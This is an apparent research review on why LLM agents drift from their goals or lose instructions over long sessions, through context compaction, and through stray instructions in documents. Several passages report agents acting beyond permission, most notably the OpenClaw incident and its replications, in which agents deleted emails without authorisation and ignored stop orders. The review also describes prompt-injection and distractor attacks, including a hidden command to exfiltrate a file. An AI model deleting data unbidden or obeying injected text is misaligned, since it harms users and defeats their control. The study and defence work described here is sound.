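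The agent also received messages that favoured the other goal. If its goal was to cut emissions, it might read about competitors' higher profits or get an email from a pension fund that needed better returns. None of the messages ordered it to change its goal. Once it had drifted, it received news articles praising its new strategy.

The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If $\alpha(t)$ is the amount the agent put into stocks that suit its goal in quarter $t$, and $\theta(t)$ is the money it had available, the share invested correctly is

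$$\phi = \frac{\sum_t \alpha(t)}{\sum_t \theta(t)}$$

Drift through actions is the fall in this share from the baseline run ($\phi_b$) to the evaluated run ($\phi_e$):

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If the agent invests 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A run that does better than its baseline counts as zero, so random differences between runs don't cancel out. An average slightly above zero therefore isn't good evidence of drift.

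Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all since superseded. When the system prompt only stated the goal, average drift after 30 quarters was between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. The drift nearly disappeared when the agent was told that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should spend its whole budget on that goal and ignore the other. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager told to maximise profits might still take complaints about pollution seriously.

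The stronger wording wasn't always enough when the agent had to switch goals. In another version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase lasted 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens.

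In this version, the researchers also measured drift through inaction, which is how much of the final portfolio was still in stocks bought for the temporary goal, compared with the baseline. These scores were consistently higher than those for drift through actions. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku almost always bought the right stocks after the switch but often failed to sell the old ones.

### Distance or imitation

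Arike and colleagues tried to find out why a longer first phase caused more drift. To test the effect of distance, they replaced the whole phase with one message that repeated a single token until it was equally long. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so the number of tokens between the instruction and the decision explains little of the effect. (A repeated token is about the blandest filler possible, so this doesn't rule out an effect of more varied text.)

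To test imitation, the researchers kept the user's messages and replaced everything the agent had written with random strings. The more random strings the context contained, the worse the agents performed. But an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, and the drift formula gives the maximum score for that. The test shows that models can imitate the form of their earlier replies, which isn't the same as adopting a rival goal. Most correlations between scores on this test and the original drift scores weren't statistically significant.

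Swapping transcripts between models is closer to the real situation. GPT-4o mini drifted less when continuing a first phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude drifted more when continuing one written by GPT-4o mini. Most of the individual differences weren't significant, and a large gap between the models remained regardless of which had written the first phase. The report's conclusion that imitation is the "primary mechanism" is therefore stronger than its evidence, which is described elsewhere in the report as only suggestive.

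### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models and a clearer system prompt. They used a score that reflects the current portfolio instead of all past purchases, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

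Here $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, and $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the money in other stocks. If the agent has invested all its money, the score is the fraction in those other stocks.

Apart from minor fluctuations, every newer model showed no drift over 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then gave the models a 30-step transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more steps. Several previously stable models drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly moved further from the goal after taking over. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

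This is better evidence of imitation than the random strings, because the transcript contains meaningful decisions and the same models kept to their assigned goal without it. But all the models continued the same transcript and inherited its portfolio as well as its text. To recover, an agent had to sell what GPT-4o mini had bought, and some agents may not have understood that they should.

Menon and colleagues tested whether ambiguous instructions explained the apparent drift by comparing two system prompts, only one of which said that the agent must use its entire budget, including stocks it already held. GPT-5 mini recovered completely only with the explicit prompt. Most other models did about the same or slightly better with that prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse. Ambiguity therefore explains much of GPT-5 mini's apparent drift, but not most of the drift in the other models.

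In another test, each model continued its own work. After it had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The context then had the new instruction at the top, followed by 15 steps of the model's own behaviour that contradicted it. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

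A plausible explanation is that drifting models give too little authority to the system prompt. To test this, the researchers put a user message right after the system prompt telling the agent to pursue the opposite goal, and then ran ten steps with no other pressure. The results don't line up well with drift:

| Model | After GPT-4o mini's transcript | Followed system prompt over user | Adopted the rewritten goal |
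|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered | Always | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | Recovered | Always | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted | Third most often | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted | Rarely | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Partly recovered | Rarely | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Rarely | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Partly recovered | More often than without reasoning | Yes |

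Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the two GPT models at prioritizing the system prompt, yet it was among the most prone to drift. Seven models are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but the mismatch makes sense. A model can rank a user's instructions below the system prompt, but that ranking doesn't help with an inherited transcript, which contains no instructions.

Inherited drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than trading. The previous model's errors may also be easier to undo in a queue, because one correct sort fixes them all.

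### Errors that accumulate in a document

Earlier mistakes can also persist in the work, even if the model never sees the old conversation. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The model makes a substantial change to a document and then has to reverse it. For example, it splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. Perfect work would restore the original, so a program can score the result by comparing it with the original.

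The main test chains ten of these round trips, for 20 edits in all. Along with the document, the model receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need, such as the organisation's reimbursement policy. These are the similarity scores with and without the unneeded files, where 100 means that the original came back intact:

| Model | 2 edits, with | 2 edits, without | 10 edits, with | 10 edits, without | 20 edits, with | 20 edits, without |
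|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 79.4 | 83.5 | 71.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 74.4 | 80.9 | 66.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 94.1 | 69.9 | 76.3 | 60.5 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 62.2 | 64.4 | 49.5 | 52.3 |

After two edits, the unneeded files made little difference in most models, and GPT-4.1 even scored slightly higher with them. After 20 edits, they lowered scores by 2.8 to 8.4 points. Testing only one or two edits would therefore have greatly underestimated the harm.

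The files didn't necessarily become more distracting over time. Every edit took place in a new session, so the model had no growing conversation to handle. But any damage to the document carried over to the next edit, so a small, constant risk of error in each session would also widen the gap. If the files had kept lowering GPT-5.2's score by the same proportion as in the first round trip, the gap after ten round trips would have been about 5 points, but it was 8.4. The same calculation for GPT-5.1 gives 20 points, but the actual gap was 6.5, so there is no consistent sign of growing distraction.

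The damage was also less gradual than it appears from the averages, since round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% or more of the total loss. By the end of the test, 55.2% of GPT-5.4's runs had included at least one of these failures, up from 13.9% after the first round trip. The scores measure whether content survived, not whether the model followed a rule about form, but if a model breaks a constraint in a shared document, the violation could persist in the same way.

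### Adherence during a coding session

McMillan's experiment measured how consistently Claude Code followed a rule over a session. The rule required every function to begin with the comment "// @tracked". The length of the instruction file, the rule's position in it, and the presence of a second file contradicting the rule made no detectable difference. Adherence was 63.7% without the contradictory file and 64.1% with it. But the odds of including the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. At that rate, adherence that started at 80% would be about 63% fifteen functions later.

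The decline wasn't steady, and it varied widely between tasks. It was steepest when the agent built an analytics dashboard, where the odds fell by about 17% per function, and milder when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds showed no overall decline when the agent added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data instead of setting out to test it, so it needs confirmation in a new experiment. The trend went in the same direction in a second codebase and with Claude Opus 4.6.

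Part of the change comes from the kind of code the agent writes at different points. The agent nearly always followed the rule in functions for page and layout files, and it wrote more of these late in a session, which made overall adherence appear to recover. But the changing mix of file types can't explain the drop within the dashboard's component files, where the comment appeared in 98% of the first three functions, 66% of the fourth to fifteenth, and 14% of later ones.

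Imitation might explain it, because once an agent has written one function without the comment, that function becomes an example for the next. It might also explain why adherence was lowest for the sidebar, where the agent was editing existing code in which no function had the comment. However, the agent didn't abandon the rule after the first omission. In sessions with an omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and 55.0% of later functions still had the comment. That is below the overall average, but these sessions were selected because they contained failures, so the lower figure doesn't show that one omission caused the next. An experimenter could test this by pausing sessions after a few functions, removing the comments in half of the sessions, and comparing what the agent writes next.

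### Two hundred noisy turns

Length and irrelevant text don't always make a model lose its instructions. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's code name and an order never to reveal a secret key. Each later user message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting material, some of it contradicting the original facts. At each turn, the model had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the 12 items.

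Neither model lost any of the 12. GPT-4o still had them all at turn 142, when the researchers stopped for lack of time, and DeepSeek had them all at turn 200. When the user proposed changing the project's name, GPT-4o mentioned the original name and asked for clarification. By contrast, Li, Liu and colleagues had found that Llama 2 drifted from its system prompt within eight rounds.

The result is evidence against the idea that any instruction fades after enough turns. But the test mostly measured recall, and its design made recall easier. The models had to answer repeated questions about the same items, and GPT-4o often repeated the items word for word in its summaries, so the context always contained a recent copy. A rule such as "don't delete anything without asking" gets no such repetition if the agent spends 200 turns reading emails.

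The models may even have needed the copies. Ma and Liu state that the conversations fit in the models' context windows, based on about 500 tokens per turn. But messages averaging 600 words would come to roughly 800 tokens each, or 160,000 over 200 turns, which is more than the 128,000 tokens these models could typically handle. If the opening message dropped out of the context window, the models must have relied on their own summaries. The test would then measure how well repetition preserves information rather than how well a model follows one distant instruction.

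### When a summary deletes the instruction

Agents that run for hours often reach the limit of their context window. The software around the model then usually performs compaction, in three steps:

1. It counts the tokens in the context and acts when they reach a threshold, often 90% to 95% of the window.
2. It asks a model, usually the same one, to summarise the work so far.
3. It starts a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

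When a summary replaces earlier messages, a rule in the system prompt stays in the context, but a rule that the user gave in an ordinary message stays only if the summary repeats it. If the summary leaves the rule out, the model can no longer attend to it, though its behavior can look the same as if it had been distracted.

In a well-known case from February 2026, the agent OpenClaw began deleting emails in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent then "lost my original instruction." Screenshots show her telling it to stop several times over three minutes while it carried on, and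 she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

The incident is well documented, but its cause is less certain because the explanation comes from Yue herself. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told another user that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files and might have missed one. Lost instructions also can't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, since those were new. Accounts of the damage differ. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a researcher who said the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it reportedly tried to delete emails.

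Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation under controlled conditions. They asked an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

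The summaries had kept the constraint in 25 of the 100 sessions. Unauthorised deletions occurred in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries had dropped the constraint (37%). The sessions weren't fully independent, because they combined 20 random starting points with five versions of the message to continue. But the difference is large, and it fits Yue's explanation.

Restating the constraint right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session shown in the paper, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Compaction can therefore both remove an instruction and add a misleading description of the task that competes with the instruction even after the user repeats it.

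Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern across seven models and 1,323 episodes. Violations rose from 0% before compaction to 30% after it. They stayed at 0% when the summary kept the rule and reached 38% when it didn't. Because the models always followed the rules that were kept, distraction can't explain much of the increase. Compaction reduced compliance with an organisation's own policies much more than with general safety norms, probably because models learn those norms in training and can follow them without a reminder.

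### What summaries keep

Compaction prompts are designed mainly to capture what the agent needs to continue, such as the goal, the current state of the work and the next steps. A constraint like "Don't delete anything until I confirm" doesn't fit any of these categories. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 such constraints into long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions, and the summaries kept an average of 17% of them. Even for a single model, GPT-5.4 mini, the rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting.

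Some of the test material was artificial. The long chats, for example, were made by joining about 128 unrelated conversations. Few users would expect one instruction to apply to all of them, although the inserted instruction was worded to apply for the rest of the session. The researchers therefore also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

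In the tool-use sessions, summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of the constraints, and the rate fell as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length, so they had less room for each part of a longer history. Summarizing a long context can therefore omit an instruction that the model could still follow at that length.

Salle and colleagues tested what this means for newer models in realistic work. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating: it may not copy the original, use the internet, or submit a version that merely wraps the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. If each compaction had removed a third of the remaining rules, almost nothing would have been left by the tenth, so a rule that makes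 it into one summary seems likely to be copied into the next. (These figures count rules missing from summaries, not rules that the agents broke.)

The loss barely showed in the agents' task scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about the same whether compaction happened every 160,000 tokens or every 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, did worse with frequent compaction on one benchmark, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60. Salle and colleagues attribute the stability to the agents saving their work in files. If a summary leaves out a detail of the program, the agent can read the code again, but it can't recover a rule that appeared only in the conversation.

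The same imbalance appears in real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

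## Reference text that reads like instructions

Compaction can delete a user's instruction, but a document can also add one the user never gave. A model asked to summarise the biography of Alexander might answer its study question about the war with Persia as well as, or instead of, writing the summary. Unlike an appended arithmetic problem, this kind of instruction isn't something the user wants done.

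DIM-Bench, from *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), asked six models to rewrite, proofread, translate or restyle texts that were themselves tasks, such as maths problems. Models sometimes solved maths problems they had been asked to translate. Llama 3.1 70B correctly translated 92% of the maths problems, but only 9% of long passages that ended in a question. It failed every time it was asked to rewrite, proofread or restyle those passages.

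### Commands and data in one stream

A model receives instructions and documents as a single sequence of tokens. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector that represents it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a standard model, the word "list" has the same embedding in a user's request as in a study question. The model has to infer from context which of the two is a command.

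Role labels can't separate a request from a document the user pastes into the same message, because both have the same label. The labels may also matter less than the style of the text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to read a token's role from a model's hidden states. They used the same web text under every role label, so the probes could learn only what the labels changed. They then applied the probes to gpt-oss-20b's hidden states for a conversation about gardening. On average, the probes gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83% with all the labels removed, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words.

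Style and labels therefore affect the same internal signal, and style had the stronger effect. But the hidden states might encode the label in a form that these probes don't detect.

Zverev and colleagues tested whether it helps to give models the missing distinction between instructions and data. Their method, ASIDE, rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. They fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over standard models trained on the same examples, even though those models had special tokens around the data. The training examples included no attacks, so the gain seems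 to come from the change to the embeddings.

However, an older method that adds a learned offset to each data token brought no consistent improvement. Marking every token evidently isn't enough if the mark is hard for the model to use. ASIDE also needs software that can identify which tokens are data. An email program can do this, but a chat program may not be able to when a user pastes a document above a question. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) has a similar requirement, because its method puts each instruction and each piece of data in its own labelled block. The model should carry out only the instructions that an explicit call names.

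Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no model of the standard design can guarantee perfect separation. If instructions and data are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart from their internal representations is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two sets of representations have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. Any overlap makes some errors unavoidable. Embeddings certainly overlap, because instructions and documents share words. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that hidden states deeper in the model, which already reflect the context, overlap too. Their result is a reason not to rely on a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often models make the mistake.

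### Harmless instructions in ordinary documents

DistractionIF, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether models mistake reference text for instructions when nobody wrote the text as an attack. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined a main task, such as translating or continuing a text, with a reference text that contains three stray instructions. They drew these from a pool of more than 40 and had Gemini 3 Pro disguise them as comments, reminders or leftovers from software. In one example, the model must extract names, places, times and events from a report on a server failure. Comments below the report contain instructions to keep lines to at most 15 characters, write Python code that follows a style standard, and use a numbered list in the weekly summary.

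The benchmark has three layouts:

- The task and the text are in the same message.
- The user sends the text first and the task in a later message.
- The task is in the system prompt, and the text is in the user's message.

GPT-4o judges each response on five yes-or-no criteria. The response has to complete the main task, ignore each of the three stray instructions, and keep the right format. It passes only if it meets all five.

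With reasoning turned off, the average pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law. They suggest that larger models infer a document's structure, identify which part is the real content, and treat the notes around it as requests to follow.

The fall looks steeper because passing requires meeting all five criteria. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, the two pass rates would correspond to meeting each one about 92% and 82% of the time.

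Su and colleagues also report no results for the same texts without the stray instructions, so readers can't calculate a compliance drop. Some responses may fail because the model did the main task badly, and others may match a stray instruction by accident. In the server example, a numbered list is a natural way to present extracted facts, but it counts as obeying the comment under the rubric. A few items in the pool, such as those presented as having the highest priority, also read more like attacks than leftover notes.

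### Is it a scaling law?

GPT-4o's judgments are one reason for doubt. It's surprising that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could pass 66% of tests that include translation and writing code. If GPT-4o overlooks poor work on the main task, small models' scores benefit most. When Harada and colleagues used GPT-4o to check lists of ten instructions, it passed three times as many responses as it should have. Su and colleagues checked 200 judgments by hand for each of several models and describe disagreements as rare, but they don't give a rate.

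The comparison by size also uses only one model family, Qwen3, whose models differ in architecture as well as size. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, while the smallest is a dense model that uses all of its parameters.

Turning reasoning on lowered the scores of the dense models, which had up to about 32 billion parameters, and raised those of all three mixture-of-experts models. One of the three has only 30 billion parameters, so total size can't explain the difference. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture and scale.

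Larger models often do better on related tests. On DIM-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B beat the 8B version in 17 of the 20 combinations of task and text, and both scored zero in the other three. Across all 20, the 70B model averaged 44% and the 8B model 16%.

In the early study *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) added a question to the end of a search result. For instance, a user asked who played Doc in *Back to the Future*, and the result ended by asking for the actor's occupation. Models with 7 billion parameters were the worst at ignoring the added question, but Llama 2 70B did worse than the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna, so size alone didn't determine resistance in this study either.

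*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) studies the reverse error, in which a model editing a pasted text inserts the user's own comment into it. Qwen3-8B did this in 53.0% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 32.7%.

Larger models may also give more weight to role labels. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models two incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain prose. They measured how often a model followed the first instruction when both were in the user's message, and how often it did so when the first was in the system prompt instead. Using the system prompt lowered adherence by 3 percentage points in the smallest Gemma 4 model, but raised it by 19 points in the next size up and by 45 in the largest. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered adherence by 29 points.

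These studies measure different things, so they don't refute the Qwen3 result, but they make it unlikely that larger models are generally worse at telling instructions from data. The DistractionIF result may be specific to helpful notes in messy documents, or to Qwen3. Running DistractionIF on other model families at several sizes, with a clean version of each text, would help settle which.

### What the likelihoods show

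Su and colleagues looked for a cause in the probabilities that models assign to good and bad responses. They used perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. They took 131 badly distracted responses from the largest Qwen3 model and correct responses from Gemini 3 Pro, then measured how surprising the smaller Qwen3 models found each kind:

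| Qwen3 model | Correct response | Distracted response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| 1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| 4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| 8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| 14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| 32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

Every model assigned lower probability to the distracted responses than to the correct ones. This gap narrowed as model size increased, except for a rise at 1.7B. Su and colleagues conclude that the gap protects smaller models and that larger models lose this protection.

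A simpler explanation is the choice of texts. All the distracted responses came from the largest Qwen3 model, and all the correct ones came from a different company's model. Larger Qwen3 models probably write more like the largest one, so they would assign its responses higher probability, distracted or not. Using one unrelated model to write both kinds of response would remove this problem.

### Training a model to ignore stray instructions

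Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 2,000 new examples, all with the task and text in one message. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, and training made the ones that met more criteria than the others more likely. These are the pass rates before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Task and text in one message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Text first, task later | 63.4% | 66.3% |
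| Task in the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |
| IFEval | 82.1% | 83.0% |

The largest gain came in a layout the model hadn't trained on, and its ordinary instruction following didn't suffer. That is encouraging, but the training examples came from the same process as the benchmark and had the same kinds of stray instruction, so the model may have learned what this benchmark's notes look like. Real documents with notes that people left in them would be a better test.

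The training also casts doubt on the perplexity account, since a model can evidently become much more resistant with little change in the ratio. Training raised the ratio only from 1.45 to 1.51, far below the smallest model's 2.24, yet the trained model's average pass rate (69.3%) was higher than the smallest model's (66.0%).

### Deliberate distraction

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, studied deliberately planted text. They inserted an unrelated problem into the user's message, along with an instruction that was incompatible with the real task. The problems were simple arithmetic, competition maths, coding, logic puzzles and matching brackets.

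The six reasoning models differed widely in how much their scores fell. On IFEval, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 88.0% to between 8.1% and 44.5%, depending on the type of problem, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 93.1% to between 85.2% and 91.4%. Both models date from early 2025.

DeepSeek-R1's score of 8.1% with the coding problems is doubtful. An AI judge found no distraction in those responses, but it found distraction in over 97% of DeepSeek-R1's answers with each of the other four types. Something other than distraction may have gone wrong in that run. Excluding that run, the lowest score is 24.3%.

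Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning problems distract models in a special way, by taking over the reasoning trace. We can check this claim because they also tested plain commands with no problem to solve. The figures are averages over the six models, with zero used for any score that the paper gives only as below 1%. MMLU-Redux is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Inserted text | MMLU-Redux | IFEval |
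|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 74.8% |
| Plain command | 28.2% | 51.0% |
| Simple arithmetic | 26.5% | 45.2% |
| Competition maths | 27.7% | 38.9% |
| Coding | 25.6% | 29.8% |
| Logic puzzle | 23.8% | 44.2% |
| Matching brackets | 27.6% | 40.1% |

On MMLU-Redux, a plain command lowered scores almost as much as any of the distractor problems. Most of the drop there seems to come from models following the wrong instruction, whether or not it includes a problem to solve.

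The IFEval results support the claim more strongly. Coding problems lowered scores by 21 points more than plain commands did, or 17.5 points more without DeepSeek-R1. But the larger drop may be due to response length. With coding problems, the four smaller models wrote an average of about 18,000 to 29,000 tokens per response, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 normally, under a limit of 32,768. Many responses probably hit that limit before the model got to the real task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose responses stayed short, scored higher with coding problems (91.4%) than with plain commands (86.7%).

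Accuracy also fell more the later the inserted text appeared in the user's message, by an average of 48.7% at the start, 52.5% in the middle and 60.4% at the end. Li, Peng and colleagues had also found that models had the most trouble ignoring an extra question when it came at the end.

Two of the paper's other claims are less well supported. Zhang and colleagues say Qwen3-4B is consistently more robust than Qwen3-8B, but on IFEval the larger model scored higher with three of the five types of problem. They also argue that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models easier to distract. The published table shows the reverse, perhaps because its columns are swapped, so it isn't good evidence either way.

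### A training defence

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues inserted distracting problems into ordinary prompts and collected responses that stuck to the real task. They fine-tuned four open models on about 5,100 of these responses, then used 1,500 pairs of good and distracted responses to train the models to prefer the good ones.

On the knowledge questions in MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-8B's average score across three types of problem rose from 4.5% to 57.8%, while its score without any inserted text fell by about two points. Nearly all of the gain came from the fine-tuning, since training on the pairs alone did very little.

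Adherence improved much less. Qwen3-8B's IFEval score under distraction rose by 9.7 points to 46.8%, well short of the 85.6% it reached without distraction. Two other models gained about 4 and 5 points. The paper's summary lists a 39.9-point gain for the fourth, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. That figure looks like a mistake, because the detailed results for the same model average 18.9%, a gain of about two points.

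The defence therefore taught the models to answer the right question more than it taught them to keep to the user's constraints. The training and the test also used the same types of problem, so it's unclear how well the defence would work against other kinds of text.

### How well newer models resist

Obvious attacks now often fail. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page that contained a hidden, plainly worded command to send a private file elsewhere. Recent OpenAI models followed the command in 0% to 2% of attempts, except for gpt-oss-20b, which followed it in 26%.

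A model could resist by recognising either that the command is part of a web page or that it resembles a familiar kind of attack. Only the first would help with a harmless comment about numbered lists, which doesn't resemble theft. Su and colleagues' results suggest that models still don't always recognise when an instruction is just part of the text they were given. The leading commercial models generally did better than the others on DistractionIF, but none of them, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, was fully robust. Irrelevant instructions can also make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, according to *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*.

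Panthi and colleagues provide the most recent figures, from October 2026, though for the reverse error. They gave 20 models 300 texts to edit, such as paragraphs, technical questions and pieces of code. Below each text was a casual remark from the user that contained no request. In one case, the user typed "I barely slept last night" under a technical question, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's edited version began a sentence with "After a sleepless night". To avoid counting coincidences, the researchers compared each result with an edit of the same text without the remark.

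These are the shares of edits that included the user's comment in three models from 2026:

| Model | Comment on the next line | After a blank line | With markers around the text | Comment that suits the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 32.0% | 36.7% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 32.3% | 3.0% | 64.3% |

The last column covers unmarked remarks in the style of the pasted text, such as a code comment typed below a piece of code. Claude Opus 4.8 never worked a casual remark into the code, but it did so with 81% of the code comments. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer the source of a text largely from its style, although the replacement remarks also differed in meaning. It suggests that stray instructions are hardest to ignore when they sound like the user.

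Explicit markers reduced the error in 19 of the 20 models, while a blank line didn't significantly reduce it in any. Adding an instruction to leave out everything beyond the markers brought the error to zero in all three models in the table. But in a check of 50 Python edits by Claude Opus 4.8, 16 were no longer valid code with that instruction, compared with none when the prompt had only the markers. Half of the 16 failed because the model had copied the marker lines into the program.

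## What restores adherence

The simplest remedy is to remind the model of the rule. Mittal tested a prompt that states the constraint first, under a heading that calls it important, then gives the task, and ends with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." Adherence was between 90% and 100% for every added task in all three models, compared with 86% to 89% on the original prompts with nothing added. Compared with the ordinary two-task prompts, adherence rose by an average of 17.7 percentage points for o4-mini, 16.9 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 12.7 for Llama-3.3-70B.

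But the reminder version also removed a task. An ordinary prompt might ask for an article in capital letters and then a trivia answer. The reminder version dropped the article and kept the other two instructions. Responses became about half as long with four of the six added tasks. With a trivia question, for example, the average fell from 558 tokens to 248.

Shorter responses can't explain the whole gain. With five arithmetic problems, average length fell by only 14%, yet adherence rose by 26 to 28 points. The first task was also missing there, and the constraint had new wording that could be clearer about scope, as in "Your entire response should be in English, capital letters only". Mittal acknowledges that the experiment didn't test these changes separately.

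The experiment with several constraints at once comes closer to isolating the reminder, because it used the same design with and without the final sentence:

| Model | Joint compliance without reminder | With reminder | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 82.8% | 5.8 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77.5% | 79.2% | 1.7 | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7% | 94.2% | 2.5 | 30% |

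Each average covers about 120 responses, so the gains amount to roughly seven, two and three responses, which could easily be chance. Across individual combinations of constraints and arithmetic problems, the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 30. (Mittal's text gives the worst loss as 20, but DeepSeek fell from 70% to 40% with five constraints and one problem.) Swings of that size are unsurprising with ten prompts per combination, so they don't show that reminders reduce adherence.

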